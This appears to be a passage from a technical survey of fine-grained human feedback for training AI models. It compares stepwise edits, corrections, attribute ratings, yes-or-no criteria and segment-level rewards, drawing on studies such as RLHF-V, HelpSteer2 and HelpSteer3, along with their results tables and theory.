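All four annotators worked on the same 100 items. Their kappa for rankings was 0.47, about the same as the estimate for InstructGPT's contractors, but their agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues treat this variation as information about the range of people's preferences. Annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so someone who left a passage unmarked might still have agreed with another annotator's mark on it.

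That is plausible, but the study didn't test it by showing annotators one another's marks. There is some indirect evidence from the professional translators who reviewed finished annotations. They mostly added marks rather than deleting them, which fits the idea that people overlook faults they would recognise if shown them, but agreement was still poor afterwards.

Counting only exact matches also exaggerates the disagreement. If two people object to the same 80-word passage but start their highlights one sentence apart, the highlights don't count as a match. Measuring how much they overlap would be more informative.

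The answer probably depends on the reason for the mark. The list of reasons includes both factual errors and complaints such as wordiness, which fits Coyne's distinction between facts and tastes. Separate agreement figures for the two would help. Even real differences in taste are hard to put into a single model. Each chain follows one annotator's marks, so some pairs push the model towards brevity and others towards detail. Unless the prompt shows which reader the response is for, the model can only learn a compromise.

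*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project at NVIDIA, took a middle position. Three to five annotators commented on each response. An annotator whose overall verdict differed sharply from the others' was usually mistaken, so the researchers kept the three annotators who agreed most. But they kept all three comments, because people who agree on how good a response is may notice different faults.

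### Rewritten pairs against ranked pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues compared seven versions of Llama using Elo, the rating system from chess. The intervals in the table are for each model's difference from the one trained on all the stepwise pairs.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | 95% interval for the difference | Elo, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
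| SFT on final rewrites | | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ranked pairs | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edits | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Full rewrites | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| Sample of stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | | 1629 |

The lead of 169 points over ranked pairs means that people would prefer the stepwise model about 73% of the time, though the interval runs from 51% to 81%. The human judges made only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, or about a dozen for each of the 21 pairings of the seven models. The model judge made 2,898 comparisons and put ranked pairs between 207 and 291 points behind the stepwise model. The advantage over ranking is probably real unless that judge is biased towards rewritten text.

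Increasing the stepwise pairs from 277 to 1,303 added only 14 points with human judges and 27 with the model judge, both well within the margin of error. One reason may be that the steps together cover the same improvement as the full-rewrite pair. If each version has a score, the gains from $a^0$ to $a^1$, $a^1$ to $a^2$ and $a^2$ to $a^3$ add up to the full rewrite's gain from $a^0$ to $a^3$.

CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that marking a single span per response might be enough, since the sample of 277 steps did well. But those steps came from fully marked responses. Training on first edits is the closest test of marking one span, and the model judge rated it clearly lower (1435 against 1602). The first disliked span isn't necessarily the most serious one, so asking people for their strongest objection might work better.

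### How much came from the rewriting

The rewritten pairs contain more human input than the ranked pairs. The chosen response is also a revision of the rejected one, so the two responses have fewer irrelevant differences. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a control in which the model revised its answers using its own feedback, or no feedback. They acknowledge that they haven't tried model-written feedback.

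D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that revision can help without any human marks. They had GPT-4-turbo revise a Llama model's answers to 32,000 prompts and paired each revision with the original. For two comparison datasets, GPT-4-turbo either picked the better of two Llama answers or wrote a fresh answer that always counted as better than Llama's. They tried several training objectives on each dataset and tested the model throughout training on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. With the best objective for each dataset, the average gain was 2.9 points for revisions, 1.6 for picked answers and 0.5 for fresh answers.

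The same strong model wrote both the fresh answers and the revisions, so the revisions' lead can't be due to a stronger model. But the revisions did worst of the three on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval. They also changed more of the original than the method's description suggests, sharing 43% of their tokens with it, compared with 39% for two independent Llama answers.

Rewriting could therefore account for much of CH-Wang and colleagues' gain. But their 8-billion-parameter model had to revise its own answers without help from a stronger model, and it may have needed people to point out the faults.

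### Why DPO can fail on nearly identical pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues report that ordinary DPO on stepwise pairs can make the model degenerate catastrophically, probably because DPO only requires the gap between the two responses' probabilities to grow. The probability of the chosen response can fall, as long as that of the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to a third response that nobody judged.

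*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows how it happens even with one-word answers. A language model scores each possible word by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that word. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Suppose the vectors are just numbers, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state by a multiple of −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5, which is towards "Yes". If the state rises by 1, the score for "Yes" rises by 1, while the scores for "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 1.5. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as intended, but also raises "Yes" relative to both.

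Something similar happened in their experiments. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests to other responses, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The best predictor of the problem was how similar the two responses were in the model's internal representations. The number of words they shared predicted it poorly, so a small edit isn't always dangerous.

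CH-Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by trying four training objectives and keeping the best on validation data. For every kind of rewritten pair, this was APO-down, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had designed. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the DPO rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, its loss is

$$\text{loss}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

This lowers the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one's more. At the start of training, when both rewards are zero, the effects on the chosen response cancel, so the update lowers only the rejected one's probability.

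This objective is an odd choice for learning from improved text. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend it when the model is already better than the chosen responses, and on their revisions it made the model worse. But it fits another result in the Elo table. SFT on the final rewrites didn't improve the model, while pairing the same rewrites with the originals raised its Elo by more than 200 points. The model seems to have learned mainly what to stop writing. SFT may also have been too weak to show an effect, because there were only 277 examples and the chosen learning rate was the highest the researchers tried.

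### Edits as demonstrations or as preferences

Users of writing assistants and coding tools produce edits all the time for their own purposes, at no cost to the developer. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, worked out when a developer can treat such edits as preferences. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user who sees response $y$ turns it into $y'$, and let $\pi_\star$ be the ideal model. They assume that

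$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

This assumes that the better $y'$ is than $y$, the more often users change $y$ into $y'$ rather than the reverse. If so, the edits follow the Bradley-Terry model and DPO is a valid way to learn from them. Random rewording fits the assumption if people are equally likely to reword in either direction, but a habit such as always deleting the last paragraph violates it, and the model would learn the habit as a preference.

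How well SFT on edits works depends on how thoroughly people edit. If a user always has at least a 60% chance of producing the ideal response, an edit removes at least 60% of the distance between the model's output distribution and the ideal one. If users fix only one or two things, SFT teaches the model to write partly corrected text.

Misra and colleagues tested this with a language model that played the user and edited responses according to hidden preferences. A thorough user applied all of those preferences, and a partial user applied only some. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to edit the trained model's responses, relative to their length, so lower is better.

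| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As predicted, SFT on summaries worked much better with thorough edits. DPO on the same thorough edits made the summaries worse than no training, even though the researchers cut off the model's output when it began repeating itself. Adding the SFT loss to DPO, which directly raises the probability of the edited text, gave by far the best summaries but didn't help with emails. No real users took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's edits satisfy the assumption.

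### Corrected image descriptions: RLHF-V

CH-Wang and colleagues avoided human-written corrections because they expected writing them to take too much effort. Other researchers have collected them, including Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, who had experts edit model responses for *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025). Corrections are easiest to justify for plain factual errors. Models describing images, for example, often mention objects that aren't there.

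For *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected the false parts of about 1,400 responses from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The corrected responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the errors concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Training took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs, so the annotators' time was probably the main expense.

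The researchers trained on each original and its correction with a version of DPO that gives the corrected words more weight:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}}\log p(y_i)+\gamma\sum_{\text{corrected}}\log p(y_i)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is 5, and $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus five times the number of corrected ones. If 6 tokens out of 60 are corrected, they get 30/84, or 36%, of the weight, instead of the 10% they would get if all tokens were weighted equally.

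People then checked 146 of the trained model's responses for errors. The share with any false statement fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, and the share with a false object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, which is the 34.8% reduction reported in the abstract. The corrections weren't the only cause, because the researchers also fine-tuned the model on an existing set of human answers to questions about images. That step alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, half of the total improvement, but didn't reduce the rate of false objects.

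Ordinary DPO did almost as well as the weighted version, at 57.5%, a difference of about three responses. This is unsurprising because DPO already takes most of its signal from the changed words. The result shows that DPO can work on pairs that differ by only a few words.

To compare corrections with rankings, Yu and colleagues replaced their data with 2,200 ranked pairs from an earlier project. About 200 corrections reduced errors as much as the ranked pairs did. The two datasets came from separate projects, so the kind of label may not be the only reason fewer corrections were needed.

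Corrections also did better than demonstrations from a stronger model. When the researchers trained on 1,200 image descriptions by GPT-4V, their model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and 75.3% of its responses contained an error. It had learned to give more detail than it could recognize in the images. A correction stays close to what the model wrote, so training on it requires little that the model can't do.

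Model-written labels soon produced better results than human corrections. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by a largely overlapping team, trained another model, LLaVA 1.5, on the human corrections. LLaVA then described non-existent objects in 28.5% of its responses, compared with 10.1% after training on pairs labelled by an open model. But the human corrections were to Muffin's responses, while LLaVA had written both responses in each model-labelled pair. When the team stopped sampling both responses in the same way from the model in training, the rate with model labels rose to 25.7%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from how the researchers obtained the responses rather than from who judged them.

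### Separate people for feedback and edits: HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3 is the largest of these collections. More than 7,000 people took part, and the cleaned data include comments on 81,642 responses and edits of 14,461. The prompts cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages other than English. Two vendors paid the annotators. One set rates by skill and region, and the other paid at least the local minimum wage.

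Commenters wrote 2 to 10 sentences on how helpful a response was, and a separate group edited the response to address the comments. Editors skipped responses that most commenters had found perfect or useless. Dividing the work exposed a problem with asking one person to do both. Some editors ignored the comments and changed what they thought needed changing, but when the researchers examined these disagreements, the commenters were right much more often. Wang and colleagues think editors had an incentive to overlook serious faults because fixing them takes longer. Bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while good ones lengthened them by 33. The translators in the earlier study, by contrast, changed too much.

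The researchers trained one model to write comments and another to edit, both starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After supervised fine-tuning, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged. Human edits keep most of the original words, so a model that copies the response predicts most tokens correctly. To fix this, the researchers paired 3,274 good edits with bad edits or unchanged responses, trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, which stopped the copying.

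A developer can use the two models to improve answers that another model has already written. The table shows the effect on answers from Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B. AlpacaEval has mostly easy prompts, Arena Hard has difficult ones, and a language model judges the answers on both.

| What happens to the first answer | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Trained models comment and edit | 62.8 | 87.0 |
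| The same, without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| A trained model comments and Nemotron edits | 66.2 | 85.4 |
| An editor trained without comments edits | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Nemotron comments on and edits its own answer | 64.6 | 84.6 |

The last two rows come close to the control that CH-Wang and colleagues lacked. On easy prompts, editing without comments worked best. On hard prompts, only the versions with a trained commenter improved on the original answer. They improved it by 0.4 to 2 points, and each score had a margin of error of about 1.5. This suggests that human feedback matters most where the model can't find its own faults, but the differences are too small to be sure.

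The headline score of 92.7 on Arena Hard required much more computing. The system wrote eight answers to each prompt, revised each one using up to 16 useful comments and let a separate model pick the best. When an earlier model picked the best answer, the system scored 91.0, compared with 88.5 for picking the best of 16 unedited answers with a similar amount of computing. In a small test with human judges, people preferred the full system's answer on 16 prompts and the original on 7, and rated 21 about equal. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

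Training on the edits can also improve a model. Wang and colleagues ran the full system on about 22,000 prompts and used the results for SFT, which raised Nemotron's Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4 without any editing at test time. SFT on 277 rewrites did not improve CH-Wang and colleagues' model, so learning from improved text alone may require far more examples.

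## Scoring separate attributes: image generation and HelpSteer2

Marks, step labels and corrections are finer than a ranking because they point to a place in the response. Annotators can also give finer feedback by rating the whole response separately on several qualities. They might give the six-sentence answer about the Moon 2 out of 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence and 2 for verbosity. These scores show a developer that the answer is weak on facts rather than style, but not which sentence is false. Fine-Grained RLHF used error categories that both located errors and separated them by type, so it couldn't measure how much separating qualities contributes by itself.

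### Predicting attributes before overall quality

Image generation is a good test of attribute scores because a picture can be beautiful and still ignore the prompt. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) expected attribute labels to produce a better reward model, especially when training examples were scarce, but their first experiment showed the opposite.

Collins and colleagues used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had generated from roughly 1,300 prompts. In an earlier study, nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would suit a particular use, such as a phone background, a T-shirt or a slide. The team averaged each image's ratings and used a threshold to divide the images into good and bad.

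One reward model learned to predict "good" or "bad" directly. The others worked in two stages:

$$x\;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\;(s^1,\dots,s^M)\;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\;\text{good or bad}$$

Here $x$ is the image and its prompt, $f$ is a small neural network that predicts $M$ attributes, and $g$ combines those predictions in a weighted sum. A developer can read the weights to see which attributes matter. The fullest version had 12 attributes. Eight described qualities of the image, such as whether it was distorted, bright or funny, and four described how well it matched the objects, adjectives, actions and relations in the prompt.

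Automatic methods, not people, labelled these attributes. PaLI, a Google model that answers questions about images, labelled each image for distortion, brightness and so on. Another method turned each prompt into questions and checked the image against them.

On held-out images, the model trained on overall scores alone matched people's judgements better than the two-stage models did. It was also much cheaper, but only because the researchers assumed that every label cost the same, which made 12 attributes cost 12 times as much as one overall score. Their own timings don't support that assumption. When people compared two images, they took 53 seconds to choose the better one overall and 56 seconds to choose the more distorted one, but only 13 to 24 seconds for each of the other seven image attributes. All eight attributes together took 3.5 times as long as the overall choice, whereas the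 equal-cost assumption would put them at eight times. Cheaper attribute labels would narrow the cost gap but wouldn't make the two-stage models more accurate.

The second stage of the two-stage models also learned from the human ratings, so these models had the same information as the simpler one, plus the attribute labels. They probably did worse because the final score was based only on the attribute predictions, so anything people cared about that those predictions didn't capture couldn't affect it. A model that predicted the attributes alongside the overall score could have used the extra labels without this restriction, but the researchers didn't test one. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the two-stage design than against attribute labels in general.

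The difference between the reward models also mattered less to people than you would expect from their accuracy scores. For *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, three people compared each of 194 pairs of new images on which the overall model and the 12-attribute model strongly disagreed. They preferred the overall model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure the other 49.5%. They could hardly judge some attributes. When asked which image was funnier, they were unsure 98.6% of the time, so paying people for that label would have been a waste.

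### When the attributes determine the answer

In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues replaced the human ratings with a rule they wrote. The rule checked whether PaLI had labelled an image photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic, and used the answers to classify the image as good or bad. They again compared a model trained only on the final classification with two-stage models.

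This time, training on the three attributes in the rule gave a better reward model than training on the verdict alone. Adding the other image attributes made little difference. Training only on attributes outside the rule made the model much worse.

Attribute labels probably helped here because they show the model which check decided the verdict. When the model sees only that the rule rejected an image, it has to work out the deciding check from many examples. This is like credit assignment, except that the model has to find which quality was responsible instead of which token.

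In the first experiment, people may have cared about qualities that weren't on the attribute list, and PaLI may have disagreed with them about those that were. Neither problem could arise in the second, where the rule used PaLI's own answers, so the list was complete and every label was correct by definition. The sharp drop with the wrong attributes shows that an incomplete list alone can cause the failure. Collins and colleagues also suggest that averaging ratings made for different uses may have made the target less clear, and that their model may have been too simple. Neither experiment used attribute labels from people, so neither can show whether such labels are worth paying for.

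### Marks on images and prompts: Rich Human Feedback

An overlapping team did collect detailed labels from people, covering both where an image went wrong and how it rated on separate qualities. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024), annotators examined 18,000 images, mostly made by versions of Stable Diffusion. They clicked on parts of the image that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt, with each click covering a small disc. They also marked the words in the prompt that the image had left out or misrepresented, and rated the image from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

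Three people annotated each image. Their scores were identical about 25% of the time and within one point about 85%. Random scoring that used all five points equally would give 4% and 23%. But these scores were bunched in the middle, which raises chance agreement, so the 85% is weaker evidence of real agreement than the comparison with 23% suggests.

The researchers averaged the scores and the marked regions, took a majority vote on the prompt words, and trained one model to predict all three. Its predictions matched people's marks better for implausible regions (correlation 0.56) than for regions that didn't match the prompt (0.21). Liang and colleagues think the marks for mismatched regions were noisier, partly because it is unclear where to click when an object is missing. Translators had the same difficulty with omitted words. Marking the prompt lets annotators record the omission, but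 the model found only about a third of the words they marked.

The team then used the model to improve Muse, a different image generator. Muse made eight images for each of about 12,600 prompts. Using only the model's plausibility scores, the team picked the best image for each prompt and fine-tuned Muse on those that scored high enough. Six people compared images from the new and old versions on 100 new prompts, and judged the new version's more plausible 52% of the time and less plausible 17% of the time. The team also had Muse redraw the regions of an image that the model predicted were faulty.

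These results show that human attribute scores and marks can be useful, but not that they are better than overall ratings, because the fine-tuned Muse was compared only with the original. A later paper, *RPO* (2025), compared two kinds of feedback for repairing images. GPT-4o wrote editing instructions from either the Rich Human Feedback marks or another model's written critique, and reward models scored the edited images. *RPO* chose the written critiques based on those scores.

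### Five ratings for every response: HelpSteer2

For text, the best evidence comes from a team at NVIDIA that collected attribute ratings and preferences on the same responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports the ratings, which came from about 1,000 annotators in the United States. They scored two responses to each of 10,681 prompts, mostly real requests that ChatGPT users had shared. Each response received a score from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

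At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the first three disagreed widely about its helpfulness. The team kept the three most similar sets of ratings for each response and dropped about 10% of the responses because the annotators still disagreed too much. In all, the team left about half of the annotations out of the dataset.

The table shows agreement as a weighted kappa, in which a disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

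| Attribute | Kappa, first annotations | Kappa, final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Clearer guidelines and extra checks account for some of the improvement. But keeping ratings because they agree also raises kappa automatically, so the first column is a better guide to how much people agree. In that column, annotators agreed more about helpfulness, which is close to a rating of overall quality, than about verbosity, so it doesn't support the idea that narrow questions are easier to agree on than broad ones. Coherence is a special case because nearly all the responses were coherent (the average was 3.64 out of 4), which leaves little real variation to agree about.

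The five ratings also contain less information than five separate measurements would. Correctness and helpfulness share about 89% of their variance, so the correctness score is almost a second helpfulness score. Verbosity is nearly unrelated to helpfulness. The team argues that this is useful because a reward model that predicts length separately is less likely to mistake it for quality.

A developer can also combine the ratings in different ways without collecting new labels. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses different combinations of HelpSteer2's attribute values as targets to test whether a model can adapt to different preferences.

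### Preferences from the same annotators

After rating both responses, the annotators chose the one they preferred, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released these judgements in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and compared reward models trained on them with those trained on the ratings.

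Before any filtering, kappa for the preferences was 0.489, about the same as for the initial helpfulness ratings. The strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores, which is unsurprising because the same people gave both within minutes. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one response, so a five-point scale is too coarse to record those differences.

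The filtering was again strict, removing pairs on which annotators disagreed widely and pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. This seems to have helped. When the team kept the pairs with wide disagreement, its best reward model's score on RewardBench, a test described below, fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When the team also used every annotation instead of the three most similar, the score fell to 92.3.

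A language model classified 61% of the explanations as discussing correctness, 30% coherence, 24% verbosity and 8% complexity. These percentages give some idea of which attributes matter to people, but they aren't independent evidence, because the annotators had instructions to prioritize following the prompt, then correctness, formatting and clarity.

### Ratings, preferences and both

The team trained every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For ratings, the model learned to predict the scores themselves by minimising the squared error. For preferences, it learned from the usual pairwise loss or from a version that uses the strength of the preference:

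$$\text{loss}=-m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", so one strong preference counts as much as three slight ones. This weighting reduces the influence of slight preferences, which were the least reliable in the repeat test described earlier.

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Its Chat-Hard category contains the closest comparisons between chat responses.

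| Training data | RewardBench overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs derived from ratings | 92.9 | 84.2 |
| Written explanations of preferences | 88.1 | 82.2 |

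Helpfulness ratings and weighted preferences did about equally well. The standard error of a score near 93 is roughly half a point, and the team also used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to report, so small differences mean little. Ignoring the strength of preferences lowered the score by 1.2 points. A standard ranking dataset doesn't record strength, so part of the apparent advantage of ratings over rankings may come from recording how much better one response is.

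The four extra attributes didn't improve the overall RewardBench score. The five-attribute model needs a weight for each attribute, and the team chose the weights that worked best on RewardBench itself. Even with that advantage, the model scored slightly below the one trained on helpfulness alone. It did better on Chat-Hard, but the choice of weights could explain that.

Training on ratings and then on preferences gave the best result. The gain seems to come from the new judgements and not just a second round of training, because a second round on pairs derived from the ratings didn't improve the result. Training on preferences first and ratings second scored only 92.2, probably because a model trained on preferences can produce scores from about −35 to 5, which is a poor starting point for predicting ratings between 0 and 4.

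The written explanations were the least useful data. A model trained to write an explanation and then give its verdict scored 88.1, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. The team suspects that a model learns why one response is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. Another possible reason is that people sometimes make up their explanations after choosing, as Wu's experiment with swapped responses suggests.

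Preferences also worked better than ratings for training a language model directly. The Llama model scored 52.8 on Arena Hard after DPO on the preferences and 47.7 after DPO on pairs derived from the ratings, but both scores were below the 55.7 it had before training. Reinforcement learning with the best reward model, which the team had improved slightly further by extrapolating its weights, raised the score to 85.0. This produced the Nemotron model whose answers HelpSteer3's editing system later revised.

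### Comparing one attribute at a time

Annotators can judge separate attributes by comparing two responses on each one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, using 182,000 pairs of generated videos. Professional annotators chose the better video, or called a tie, separately for visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. They also scored each video from 1 to 5 on those attributes.

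The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. The table shows how often each model agreed with people about which video was better, excluding ties.

| Judgement | Trained on scores | Trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 73.6% | 77.1% |
| Motion | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Match to the prompt | 71.0% | 71.6% |
| Overall | 70.2% | 72.6% |

Training on comparisons worked better at every training set size the researchers tried. Liu and colleagues say this is because annotators can often tell two videos apart even when they give them the same score, which the HelpSteer2 results also suggest. The test somewhat favours comparisons because its own labels are comparisons. On a second benchmark of older, shorter videos, the two models were almost equally accurate (71.1% and 71.2%).

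### Yes-or-no criteria

Another way to avoid the problems of a five-point scale is to ask only whether a response meets a criterion. People may disagree about whether an answer deserves 3 or 4 for clarity but agree that it is clear. *SoliReward* (2025) cites about 89% agreement for one such checklist used on generated images and videos, though some of this raw agreement could be due to chance.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, built reward data of this kind from comments that people had written for HelpSteer3. A language model turned each comment into criteria with verdicts, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and had to quote the part of the comment that supported each one. The team kept a criterion only if the other annotators' comments contained a similar one, which cut 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. In a small check, three volunteers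 judged whether the criteria and verdicts were faithful to the comments. The majority approved 88.9% of them, but agreement among the volunteers was moderate (kappa = 0.447).

The reward model takes a prompt, a response and one criterion, and predicts "yes" or "no". Its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The table compares its results on two benchmarks with those of a model trained on people's preferences between the same responses. Both benchmarks mainly test whether a reward model scores correct answers higher than incorrect ones.

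| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on one yes-or-no label, "helpful" | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many criteria, tested with "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many criteria, tested with a criterion suited to each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The last model's lead over preferences is 5.1 and 7.4 points, but much of it comes from choosing a suitable criterion for each category of test question. With one fixed criterion, the lead falls to 3.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.0 on JudgeBench, which has only a few hundred questions. Choosing the criterion helps when the developer knows what matters for a given request, which is also when attribute labels helped in Collins and colleagues' second experiment.

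The team also used the criteria to train Qwen3-32B, an open language model, with reinforcement learning. Its score on a newer version of Arena Hard rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 using the reward model trained on preferences. But only the reward model that used the criteria wrote out reasoning before each verdict, so the 8-point difference can't be attributed to the labels alone.

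## When whole-response labels are enough: theory and derived token rewards

Finer labels have had mixed results, and it is hard to tell why from the experiments because they change several things at once. A mathematical model can keep the task and the judge fixed and vary only how much of a response each label covers.

### Verdicts and numerical totals

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyses an agent that takes $H$ steps in each episode. For a language model, an episode would be a response and a step a token or a sentence. Each step earns a hidden reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, and the agent tries to maximise the sum. The researchers divide every episode into $m$ segments of equal length and give the agent one label per segment. Each label covers the whole response when $m=1$ and a single step when $m=H$.

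They compare two kinds of label. A numerical label is the segment's total reward plus noise. A binary label is a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the chance of a thumbs up is σ(total), where σ is the sigmoid function that the Bradley-Terry model also uses to turn score differences into preferences. They measure learning by regret, which is the reward the agent loses over $K$ episodes because it doesn't yet know the best policy (rule for choosing actions).

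With binary labels, the bound on their algorithm's regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

and they prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor of almost this size. With numerical labels, regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{HK}$ however many segments there are, apart from logarithmic terms. They prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate.

The exponential factor comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid. Suppose an episode has 12 steps and $r_{\max}$ is 1, so $Hr_{\max}=12$. A flawless response earns 1 at every step. A second response slips at one step and earns 0 there. The table shows how often the affected segment gets a thumbs up, with and without the slip.

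| Segments ($m$) | Thumbs up without the slip | Thumbs up with the slip | Factor in the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9994% | 99.9983% | 403 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 4.5 |
| 12 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 1.6 |

With a single label, the totals are 12 and 11, and both responses get a thumbs up almost every time. Their chances of a thumbs down differ by about one in 100,000, so the agent would need a very large number of labels to detect the slip. Shorter segments have smaller totals, which lie where the sigmoid is steep. Average regret falls with the square root of the number of episodes. If we ignore the other terms in the bound, a factor of 403 means roughly 160,000 times as many episodes are needed to reach the same average regret, and a factor of 4.5 means about 20 times as many.

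A numerical total is 1 lower for the response with the slip, however long the segment, so it does not saturate. More segments give the agent more numbers, but each number covers fewer steps. These two effects cancel when the agent only needs to estimate an episode's total.

Du and colleagues' simulations, which used no human labels, fit the theory. In a problem with nine states and episodes of 100 steps, regret with binary labels rose very steeply as the number of segments per episode fell from 20 to one. In a smaller problem with numerical labels, regret barely changed with the number of segments.

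The result is a reason for caution about using thumbs up and thumbs down on long responses, but it applies less directly to rankings, where the sigmoid acts on the difference between two scores. If an annotator compares the flawless response with the one that has a slip, the difference is 1, and the better response wins 73% of the time. The sigmoid's flat ends matter only when one response is far better than the other. People who give a thumbs up or down may also avoid the problem by raising their standards. In the model, a response with a total of zero always has a 50% chance of a thumbs up, but annotators who are used to good responses might approve only the best ones.

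Du and colleagues' algorithms learn a separate reward for every combination of state and action. This is impossible for text, where the state is everything written so far and almost never repeats. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The exponential factor remains with binary labels, and the number of segments again makes almost no difference with numerical labels.

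The lower bound for binary labels with $m$ segments is proportional to $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)\sqrt{m}$. In the 12-step example, this expression is about 403 with one segment, 9.0 with four and 5.7 with twelve. If actual regret follows the bound, most of the benefit comes from the first few cuts, while each further cut requires another label.

Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm decide where to cut after it has seen the episode. In the bound, each segment of length $\ell$ adds about $e^{\ell r_{\max}}$ to a sum inside a square root. With $r_{\max}=1$, splitting twelve steps into four segments of three adds $4e^3\approx 80$. Splitting them into one segment of six and three of two adds $e^6+3e^2\approx 426$, which makes that part of the bound 2.3 times as large. Equal segments therefore give the lowest bound, and in simulations regret generally rose as the segments became more uneven. They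 leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments. The simulations used the same cuts in every episode, so they didn't test cuts that depend on the content.

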